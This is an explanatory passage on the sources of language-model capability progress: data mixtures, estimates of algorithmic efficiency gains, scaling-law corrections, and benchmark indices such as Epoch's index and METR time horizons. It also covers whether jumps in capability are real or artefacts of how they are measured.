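Data from each domain improved performance in that domain, so the mixture gives developers coarse control over a model's abilities. Effects on other areas are harder to predict. Mathematics data helped with competitive programming but hurt results on a test of reading programs, though both involve code. Zhao and colleagues attribute the earlier belief that code improves reasoning to broader definitions of code, which included pages where programs come with explanations. They think the explanations and worked steps produce much of the benefit.

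Their figures for pure code measure the effect of replacing other data with code, though. Removing the code left more room for every other domain, including mathematics, so some of the damage that code appears to do to mathematics comes from training on less mathematics. A developer with a fixed compute budget faces the same trade-off, but the experiment doesn't establish that code interferes with mathematical ability. The pattern held for models of several sizes and designs, so it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

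The experiment with structured mathematics suggests that choosing texts within a domain gives finer control. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text and used it to pick mathematics laid out like code, with indented steps and many symbols. The selected texts were on average about five times as long as ordinary samples. The gains could therefore come from length, explicit steps or layout, which the researchers did not vary separately.

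*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on mixtures of general mathematical web pages and worked solutions, varying the share of worked solutions from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The loss was lowest at 20%. Holding back the worked solutions until later in training raised the loss on GSM8K.

The order of training data can matter even when the shares are identical. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model on 400 billion tokens of code followed by 150 billion tokens of mathematics, and another on the same amounts mixed together. The model that saw code first scored 21.9% on GSM8K, against 17.6% for the mixed one. When the models could write and run Python programs to solve the problems, the mixed one scored higher, at 19.7% against 17.4%.

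Training on data from one domain can also improve skills in another. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) introduced a cleaner collection of mathematical web pages, and models with 8 billion weights improved at programming as well when trained on it, scoring 3 points higher on one test than with a competing collection. The researchers had not aimed to improve programming, and they traced the gain to millions of pages that happened to contain code snippets. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced answers back to the training data and found that factual answers relied heavily on individual documents, while reasoning drew a little on each of many documents that demonstrated similar procedures. This suggests a more general reason why skills are hard to match to particular data, since a developer who wants a reasoning skill has no single batch of text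 to add.

Late in training, developers come closer to choosing which skills a model learns. After pretraining, the Olmo 3 team trained their model on another 100 billion tokens chosen for particular abilities, a phase they call midtraining. To test each candidate dataset, they briefly trained the pretrained model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, then measured the change in its scores. For mathematics they ran 80 of these tests on 25 datasets. One dataset came from asking a language model for 100 new problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems that accompany the MATH test. It contained just over a billion tokens and raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. A set of rewritten Python programs raised the score on a programming test by 5 points, and by 13.5 points when the team used two and a half times as much of the data.

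These are large, deliberate gains, but *Olmo 3* measures them from the score before the extra training, so they include any gain that web text alone would have produced. The targeting was also less exact than it looks, because the problems modelled on MATH raised GSM8K by 13.9 points, slightly more than they raised MATH. The team could write such data only because it already had thousands of example problems, and developers have nothing comparable to add for a skill that nobody can yet demonstrate in text.

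Small changes in the shares may also have abrupt effects. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that models learn a body of facts suddenly once its share of the mixture passes a threshold, which depends on the size of the model. A 30-million-weight proxy could then learn nothing from a share of text that would be enough for a much larger model. The smooth curve fitted to a swarm cannot represent a threshold, so it would underestimate the domain's value, and developers would see the gain only after training the large model.

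## Architecture, and gains that grow with scale

Since the early 2010s, developers have replaced most of the recipe, including the layout of the network, the optimizer, the normalization layers and the split of compute between model size and data. Researchers express the combined benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the same measure developers use to judge a single ablation. The best-known estimate puts the total at about 22,000-fold. When other researchers tried to rebuild that figure from individual inventions, they found less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as the training run grows.

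### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test losses for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia text and a standard collection of English, and fitted a scaling law with an added term for the calendar:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−aY) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bY)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and Y the publication date in years from a reference date. The other letters are fitted constants. If two models have the same size and amount of data but the later one has a lower loss, only Y can account for the difference, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the factor of 22,000.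 Compute budgets grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on this account spending contributed more than algorithms.

Ho and colleagues call the extension naive. No later model in their data matched an earlier one with even 10,000 times less compute, let alone 22,000 times less. The calendar term also picks up anything else that improved over time, such as cleaner training text. Developers tended to adopt better algorithms and larger runs together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

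Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this last problem could badly bias the result. Developers decide how much to spend after learning from small experiments how good their algorithms are. A company with excellent algorithms may not use a huge dataset, because it is already ahead. The largest runs in the sample would then tend to have worse algorithms, and extra data would look less useful than it is.

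The fitted exponents are consistent with that explanation. In controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, so ten times the data cuts the data term by 57%. In the historical fit, β is about 0.04, so ten times the data cuts it by only 9%. The rate of progress is the calendar coefficient divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate comes out nine times too high.

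Gundlach and colleagues describe this correction as a cut of about an order of magnitude, but the factor of nine applies to the yearly growth rate. Taken literally, it reduces 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3, rather than to 2,400. Whitfill doesn't defend a figure that small and calls the factor of nine a first pass, because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. If the companies with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the historical fit understates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when that correlation was positive and 93% when it was negative.

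Newer data haven't settled the matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and finds that capability at a fixed compute budget rises by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year on its scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some usual assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

### Adding up individual inventions

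Gundlach and colleagues instead approached the total by measuring inventions one at a time. They swapped single components of a Transformer with 3.6 million weights and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's computation instead of after | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
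| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

Multiplying the separate gains from these changes, apart from the optimizer, predicts a combined gain of 3.55×. But when Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that undid all these changes at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. The gains overlap, which also explains why the changes since the pre-Transformer design were worth 7.9× together and not the 21.7× predicted by multiplying them. The researchers compare undoing one change at a time to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so testing parts this way would overrate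 each of them.

The size of the overlap is uncertain because it depends on how the gain is estimated. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs gave a gain of 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

They then included published estimates for improvements they could not test well at this size: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3× for better data and about 1.6× for better tokenization. That brought the total to about 76×, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

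### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

The older design in these comparisons is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which was standard for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it, whereas a Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, tuned the learning rate for each, and fitted the loss above a floor of 1.9 as a power of compute. The exponent was −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute cuts this reducible loss by about 19% for the Transformer and about 14% for the LSTM.

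That small difference becomes large when converted to compute. To lower the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5, the Transformer needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27, times the compute. The LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98, times, so the gap between them widens by a factor of about 3.6. Gundlach and colleagues report a gap of 7.9× at the easier target and 29× at the harder one. The Transformer's design was the same in both comparisons, and only the size of the run differed.

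The smaller inventions, by contrast, help by roughly the same factor at any size. The Retro Transformer had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, and switching the optimizer also left the slope almost unchanged.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly divides advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. Adding the compute-dependent advances to a small model either had no effect or made it slightly worse. All the compute-dependent advances studied alter the attention mechanism, but the researchers could not explain why some changes depend on scale.

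### The Kaplan rule, a design error

The split of compute between weights and data is also a design choice, and the standard advice on it was wrong for about two years. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small models to work out the best split. Their rule was to grow model size as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following the rule would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. For a run of 10^23 operations, the rule gives about 220 billion weights and 75 billion tokens, or a third of a token per weight.

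In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind researchers reversed that advice. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion weights, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks, beat other models with up to 530 billion weights, and takes less compute to run.

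The best ratio in these results is about 20 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found three conflicting ways to count the weights of DeepMind's test models, but the ratio was about the same under each. At that ratio, the run of 10^23 operations should have used about 29 billion weights and 580 billion tokens.

The mistake came from details of the small experiments. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues first reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time. They tracked the exponent for model size, which is 0.5 when size and data grow equally. (They quote the 2020 value as 0.88, where other researchers quote 0.73.)

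| Step | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close match to the 2020 set-up | about 0.88 |
| Count the operations in the last layer | 0.70 |
| Correct the learning-rate warmup | 0.60 |
| Tune the optimizer | 0.52 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It takes up a large share of the compute in a narrow model, so leaving it out of the count makes small models appear to use less compute than they do. The warmup, when the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of the length of the run. That is about 1% of a run of 131 billion tokens but nearly a third of a run of 5 billion, so the warmup distorted the short runs most.

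Pearce and Song confirmed the diagnosis in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). They assumed that Chinchilla's law was true and simulated 20 models in the size range Kaplan's team had used, leaving embedding weights out of the parameter count as that team had done. The simulated data gave an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73.

Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes if Chinchilla's law is right. The formula gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. The rule wasted little compute at small scale, which is why the problem was hard to see in small models. The formula assumes a developer followed the rule exactly, and for many models of the period nobody knows which rule the developer used.

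The correction also has a small error. One of DeepMind's methods, which many developers adopted, is to train models of several sizes at a fixed compute budget, fit a parabola to their losses and choose the size at its lowest point. The true curve is lopsided, so that point is slightly off. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to published data for Meta's Llama 3 and estimates that it would have made the model too small and wasted 6.5% of the compute budget, or about $1.4 million.

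### How two changes make up most of the total

With the Kaplan correction included, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model. They estimate a 352× gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow the Kaplan rule, and 3.7× from rebalancing model size and data. Mixture-of-experts designs and the small inventions together contribute another 2.6×. These gains multiply to about 3,360×.

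Because the gains multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. The first two come to log₁₀ 352 + log₁₀ 3.7 = 2.55 + 0.57, or about 3.1. The logarithm of 3,360 is 3.53, so these two changes account for 88% of the total, and the switch from LSTMs alone accounts for 72%. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in their exponents could explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

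The 352× is an extrapolation from tiny models. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. A model with a loss of 5.3 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%. The largest run used at most about 2 × 10^17 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, so the extrapolation extends to at least 60,000 times as much computation.

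Small errors grow large over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the predicted losses at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they fixed the curves in a different way, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case, so that conclusion is safer than the 3,360× figure. But the LSTM's exponent is uncertain. Little published work exists on scaling LSTMs, and the researchers acknowledge that heavier tuning at every size might have narrowed the gap.

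They may also have understated the role of scale by treating mixture-of-experts as a flat 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that estimate 7× at 10^22 operations and 20× at 10^20. Those figures disagree, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

### Most proposed changes do nothing

Only a small fraction of proposed architectural inventions have succeeded. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published modifications of the Transformer in one codebase, with one training recipe and a model of about 220 million weights. Most did not improve performance. The researchers suspected that many had worked only in their inventors' original setups.

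Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent, trying 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Each version trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same hyperparameters, and the team averaged its scores on 12 tests. Across three baseline runs with different seeds, that average varied by about 0.2 percentage points from chance alone.

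After allowing for the number of comparisons, only two changes beat the baseline. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, added 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, a mixed arrangement of normalization layers, added 0.7. Five changes were clearly harmful. When the team then trained larger versions with 3 billion weights, HybridNorm diverged with all three seeds, apparently because its arrangement lets signals grow too much in a deeper network.

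Zhao and colleagues did not tune the recipe for each change, so they may have missed some good ones. They argue that separate tuning would have made the comparison less clean. They also chose the changes by hand. The inventors of two changes that failed the test had reported benefits in far larger models, and an experiment at 3 billion weights can't rule out a gain that appears only at several hundred billion.

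Their results do contain a hint of that pattern. All seven promising changes that finished at 3 billion weights had a larger advantage there than at 1.2 billion. The advantages ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 points at the smaller size and from 0.9 to 1.7 at the larger. But the researchers ran the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would raise all seven advantages.

The experiment also weakens the case for judging architectures by loss. One change replaced the function that makes attention weights add up to 1 with a sigmoid. The resulting model's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average test score was 16 points lower. Models with the same data and nearly the same loss can differ greatly in skill when their attention mechanisms differ. This is an exception to the rule that Lourie and colleagues relied on for their small-scale tests.

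### Better models or better data?

Patel and Han compared two kinds of designed change, data and model recipes, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. On a set of fairly easy tests, better data was worth 12.0× in compute and better recipes were worth 3.7×.

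Multiplying those figures would give 44×, but moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair gave 15× over six years, or about 1.57× a year. Both totals imply yearly gains far below the threefold that Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han give several reasons for the gap, including small runs and easy tests, and they expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

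They also doubt that compute-equivalent gain is the right measure for much model research. Many inventions make large runs possible by keeping gradients from exploding, fitting the network into memory or letting thousands of chips work together. Such an invention shows almost no gain in a small test, which would have worked without it.

### Does the gain belong to design or to compute?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that capability is a product, C = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers can then divide C by T and call what remains algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme case in which algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them:

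C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both start at 10, so their product C is 100. If both rise to 100, C becomes 10,000, and the share of that gain credited to each depends on which rises first.

| Order | Gain from better algorithms | Gain from more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first | 1× | 100× |
| Compute first | 10× | 10× |

Both rows reach the same end result, and neither is more correct. Ho and colleagues divided the credit using the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over the possible orders. On a logarithmic scale, that would give compute three quarters of the credit in this example. The average is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't identify a part of the gain that algorithms would have produced alone.

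The choice of baseline raises a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. Someone who looked only at the comparison with LSTMs could therefore infer steady invention in years when nobody invented anything.

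Holding compute fixed gives some idea of how much of the apparent progress depends on increased spending. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' projections, Forethought estimates that the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400× with compute growing as it actually did, but 155× for runs kept at 10^18 operations. With compute fixed, the doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch away from LSTMs.

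Growing budgets also help developers notice scale-dependent changes that small tests missed. Forethought argues that if nobody had found the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one. The missed capability would by then be an overhang, available on existing chips as soon as someone tried the design.

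## What the shape of a capability trajectory is, and what it would mean to govern it

Compute-equivalent gains measure reductions in the compute needed to reach a given result. The dispute over whether progress is smooth or abrupt concerns the results themselves. A capability trajectory plots these results over successive model generations. Its slope is the average gain per generation or per year. Its smoothness is the absence of jumps, meaning steps much larger than the ones around them. Its profile is how the gain divides among skills.

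Two labs can match on one of these features and differ on the others, as these invented scores show.

| Generation | Lab A maths | Lab A coding | Lab A average | Lab B maths | Lab B coding | Lab B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 104 | 100 | 102 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 108 | 100 | 104 |
| 4 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 150 | 110 | 130 |

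Both labs' averages rise by 30 points over three steps, so the slopes are equal. Lab A's largest step is 10 points and Lab B's is 26. Lab A improves equally at both skills, while Lab B gains 50 points in maths and 10 in coding. A regulator who knew only the slope would expect the same warning from both labs, but would get almost none from Lab B.

A yearly slope also depends on how often a lab releases models. If Lab B released its four generations in half the time, its gain per year would double and its gain per generation would stay the same.

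### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The method treats each model as having a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index that covers only mathematics:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. θ, b and a take the values that best fit the recorded answers. If a is 1, a model answers correctly 12% of the time when its ability is two units below the question's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 88% when its ability is two units above.

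Under this formula, when ability rises steadily, the score on any single benchmark stays near the bottom at first, climbs quickly through the middle and flattens near the top. Converting scores to abilities removes those bends, so the index tends to look smoother than the benchmark scores it is built from.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as the website Globaia explains. Only the gap between scores is therefore meaningful, and a model's score can move by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index.

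The slope has steepened. Epoch AI split the series at April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after, roughly 90% faster, although scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI divided the models by type instead. Record-setting reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

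Since late 2024, progress at the frontier has also looked smooth. For early September 2026, the trend line gave 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 166.

Part of that smoothness comes from combining companies, because a single lab's trajectory can contain jumps that the industry's does not. The 13 record-setting reasoning models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and each model raises the frontier only by the amount it beats the previous record. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier rose by 0.8 points, because an OpenAI model had already reached 161.7, but Anthropic's own best score rose by 4.8 points, twelve days after its previous release. Meta's best score went from 133.0 in April 2025 to 152.6 a year later, with no model in between.

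The index is also too noisy to measure small steps. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress at the current slope. Since the end of 2024, each new record has beaten the previous one by 3.2 points or less.

In its April report, Epoch AI tested the shape of the curve as well as its slope. It fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date, to four series and scored each by how well it predicted later models. For three of the series, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't clearly distinguish a jump from a gradual acceleration.

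A single straight line best fit the fourth series, which came from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The three series that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

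A single number per model can't show how its abilities vary across subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks the index down by subject. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164. It scores a record 170 on mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, combines different tests and has the two models tied at 53 on its own scale.

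High scores also don't establish that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest index scores.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives models tasks and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. It then fits an S-shaped curve of a model's success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. At the faster rate, horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year.

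Growth like that curves steeply upward when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI fits its curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so a steady doubling time counts as a constant slope.

METR's main problem is a shortage of long tasks. The January update enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, METR lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. Above that level, METR could not tell a jump from a plateau. METR also skips some releases, which can make the next model it measures look like a larger step than it was.

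The choice of success rate matters as well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 90% range or wider | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

The ranges in the table are 95% intervals. The 50% horizon doubled in two months, which looks like a jump, but the 80% horizon, which matters more to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, rose by 6%. The doubling may be partly noise, since GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours lies inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

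A related series shows how far two measurements of one model can diverge. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that models must answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that time horizons on these tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They put Astra's at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra came close to the top of their test suite. Astra was years ahead of this forecast but on trend on Epoch AI's index.

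### How a metric can create a jump

Suppose a task counts as solved only if the model gets every token right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each token right with probability p, it solves a ten-token task with probability p¹⁰ and a hundred-token task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Ten tokens in a row | A hundred tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | about 0% |
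| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per token improves gradually down the table, but on the hundred-token task the model seems to have no ability until per-token accuracy passes 0.95, and then it suddenly seems to have a good deal. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in 2023 that the choice of metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump in this way. They were responding to reports that large language models acquire some abilities abruptly as they grow.

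An artefact of this kind can still matter in practice. For someone who needs all hundred tokens to be right, the model does go from useless to useful. But a developer who tracked accuracy per token could have seen the change coming.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets out checks for telling real transitions from artefacts. The simplest is to replace exact-match scoring with a continuous score. In the example above, the logarithm of the success rate is 10 or 100 times the logarithm of p, so it rises without a sudden jump.

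Another check is to score easy and hard questions separately. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each, and a model family's score on the hard ones rises by ten points every generation. If its score on the easy ones falls by ten points for two generations and then levels off, the total stays flat and then starts to climb, even though progress on the hard questions was steady.

Researchers should also vary the prompt, because worked examples in it can supply part of the ability a test appears to find in the model. The most demanding check is to look inside the network for a new mechanism, then disable or alter it to see whether the ability goes away. Zhao would call a capability mechanistically emergent only if a larger model does the task in a qualitatively different way from a smaller one.

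Some jumps could pass all these checks and still be invisible in the loss curve. In a simplified model that Zhao describes, a network learns separate skills one at a time, and each unlearned skill adds to the loss in proportion to how often it is needed in the training text. If a skill is needed for one token in ten thousand, the network could go from lacking it to having it fully while the total loss fell by about 0.0001. The loss curve would look smooth because it averages over thousands of such events.

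### Four experiments that would test each level

Saying that a level governs a feature of the trajectory means predicting what would happen if someone changed only that level. Four experiments make this kind of change, and the two positions predict different results for them.

| Experiment | If gradient descent governs | If the development process governs |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe and compute, new seed | Smoothness and profile vary: skills appear at different points, or not at all | Runs closely match on all three features |
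| Same compute, new recipe | Slope and profile barely move: different recipes reach similar skills | Slope and profile both move |
| Same recipe, more compute | Smoothness suffers: skills appear abruptly that nobody planned | Gains are steady and the profile keeps its shape |
| Same recipe apart from the data mixture | Profile moves in ways the developers didn't intend | Profile moves towards the skills they chose |

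Training again with a new seed tests only how much chance affects the path gradient descent takes. Even if all the runs match, gradient descent could still have regular tendencies, such as learning common patterns before rare ones, that shape every run in the same way. Changing the recipe tests this better. If very different recipes led to the same skills in the same order, their shared use of gradient descent would be a likely cause, though they might also share much of their training text.

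Researchers have done versions of all four, mostly on small models. Tencent's team retrained its 1.2-billion-weight baseline with new seeds and found only small differences in average test score. DeepMind compared recipes at equal compute on much larger models, Chinchilla and Gopher, which have 70 billion weights or more. Reflection forecast Beam's loss for a fixed recipe with more compute, and the forecast held well beyond the largest test model, but it didn't cover individual skills. Controlled comparisons of data mixtures mostly used models with about a billion weights, and a few used around 8 billion.

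These experiments mostly compare finished models at one point, but a trajectory spans several generations. A direct test at the frontier would be extremely expensive. Developers train a large model only once, so they have no second seed to compare it with. They also tend to change the recipe, data and compute together between generations, so neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's horizons can separate their effects.

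The size of each change matters too. Two seeds differ only by chance, but two recipes can differ by a minor adjustment or by as much as an LSTM differs from a Transformer. A fair comparison would use the range of recipes that developers might realistically choose for their next model, and nobody outside the companies knows that range well.

### Compute belongs to neither level

If a lab never changes its recipe but multiplies its training compute by ten in each generation, the scaling law predicts that its reducible loss will fall by the same fraction every time. The lab's progress has a steady slope, although neither its engineering nor its update rule has changed. If its compute stops growing, the slope drops to zero, again with no change to either.

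People at the lab decide how much compute a run gets, but revenue, investors and the supply of chips limit their choice, so the development process is only partly responsible for the amount. A better recipe may help to attract money, which makes the effects of the development process and of funding hard to separate over several years, but it doesn't produce the chips.

Epoch AI combines the trend in its index scores with data on how much compute developers used to train each model, and estimates statistically how much of the capability gains came from larger training runs and how much from better software. Software here means whatever lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so it covers both levels, the recipe and what gradient descent does with it. A large software share would therefore show that something other than the size of the run mattered, but not which level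 was responsible.

More compute can also work through the outer loop, which took most of the research spending at the companies Denain and Wu examined. A lab that doubles its compute and uses the increase for experiments may end up with a better recipe and a final run of the same size. The third experiment in the table therefore has to enlarge only the final run and hold the lab's other experiments fixed.

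### When the question has no single answer

The effects of the two levels and of compute can depend on one another. A model may learn a body of facts only once those facts make up a large enough share of the training text, and the share needed depends on the model's size. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill appears as follows.

| Share of relevant text | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Absent | Absent |
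| 1% | Absent | Present |

A lab moves from the small run with 0.3% to the large run with 1%, and the skill appears. Starting from the old model, changing only the mixture or only the compute would not have added the skill, and starting from the new model, undoing either change would remove it. The mixture therefore gets either none of the credit or all of it, depending on which model one starts from, and the same is true of compute.

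The threshold also depends on how the network learns through gradient descent. Near the threshold, training might produce the skill with some random seeds and not with others. Far above or below it, every seed would give the same result. An engineer could therefore conclude that gradient descent's path is irrelevant after testing seeds at a share of 3%, or that it decides everything after testing them at 0.9%.

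Patel and Han's experiment with public recipes and datasets shows a milder version of this in real models, where the gains from better data and better recipes overlapped. A better recipe gave a lab still using the old data the equivalent of 3.7× the compute, but gave a lab already using the better data only about 1.25×. To say which level governs the slope, one would have to specify the starting models and the range of changes allowed.

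## The case that gradient descent governs the trajectory

People who think gradient descent shapes AI progress point to the sudden arrival of new skills, the regularity of the scaling law, and the possibility that a trained model could start improving faster than training can improve it. These arguments are independent and concern different features of the trajectory.

### The argument from jumps

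The argument from sudden skills has four steps:

1. Developers choose the loss and the data, but gradient descent finds the mechanisms that lower the loss. Nobody writes a skill into the weights.
2. Single skills appear abruptly, either from one model size to the next or during one training run.
3. Developers can't schedule a skill's arrival from outside.
4. So jumps in capability come from gradient descent and not from the development process.

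Few people dispute the first step, which is what Soares and Yudkowsky mean by "grown, not crafted". The disagreement is over abruptness and timing.

Wei and colleagues produced one of the two 2022 findings that started the debate about abruptness. They compared hundreds of test results from several model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. As Hong and Hong summarise the work in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), scores on arithmetic, translation and some other tasks rose in steps as models grew, so nobody could have extrapolated them from smaller models.

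Olsson and colleagues found a step of this kind inside single training runs. They studied attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that compute how much each token draws on each earlier one. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", two heads together can find the earlier "A B" and predict "C". Olsson's team called the heads that do this induction heads. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, these heads formed in a narrow window between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During it, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

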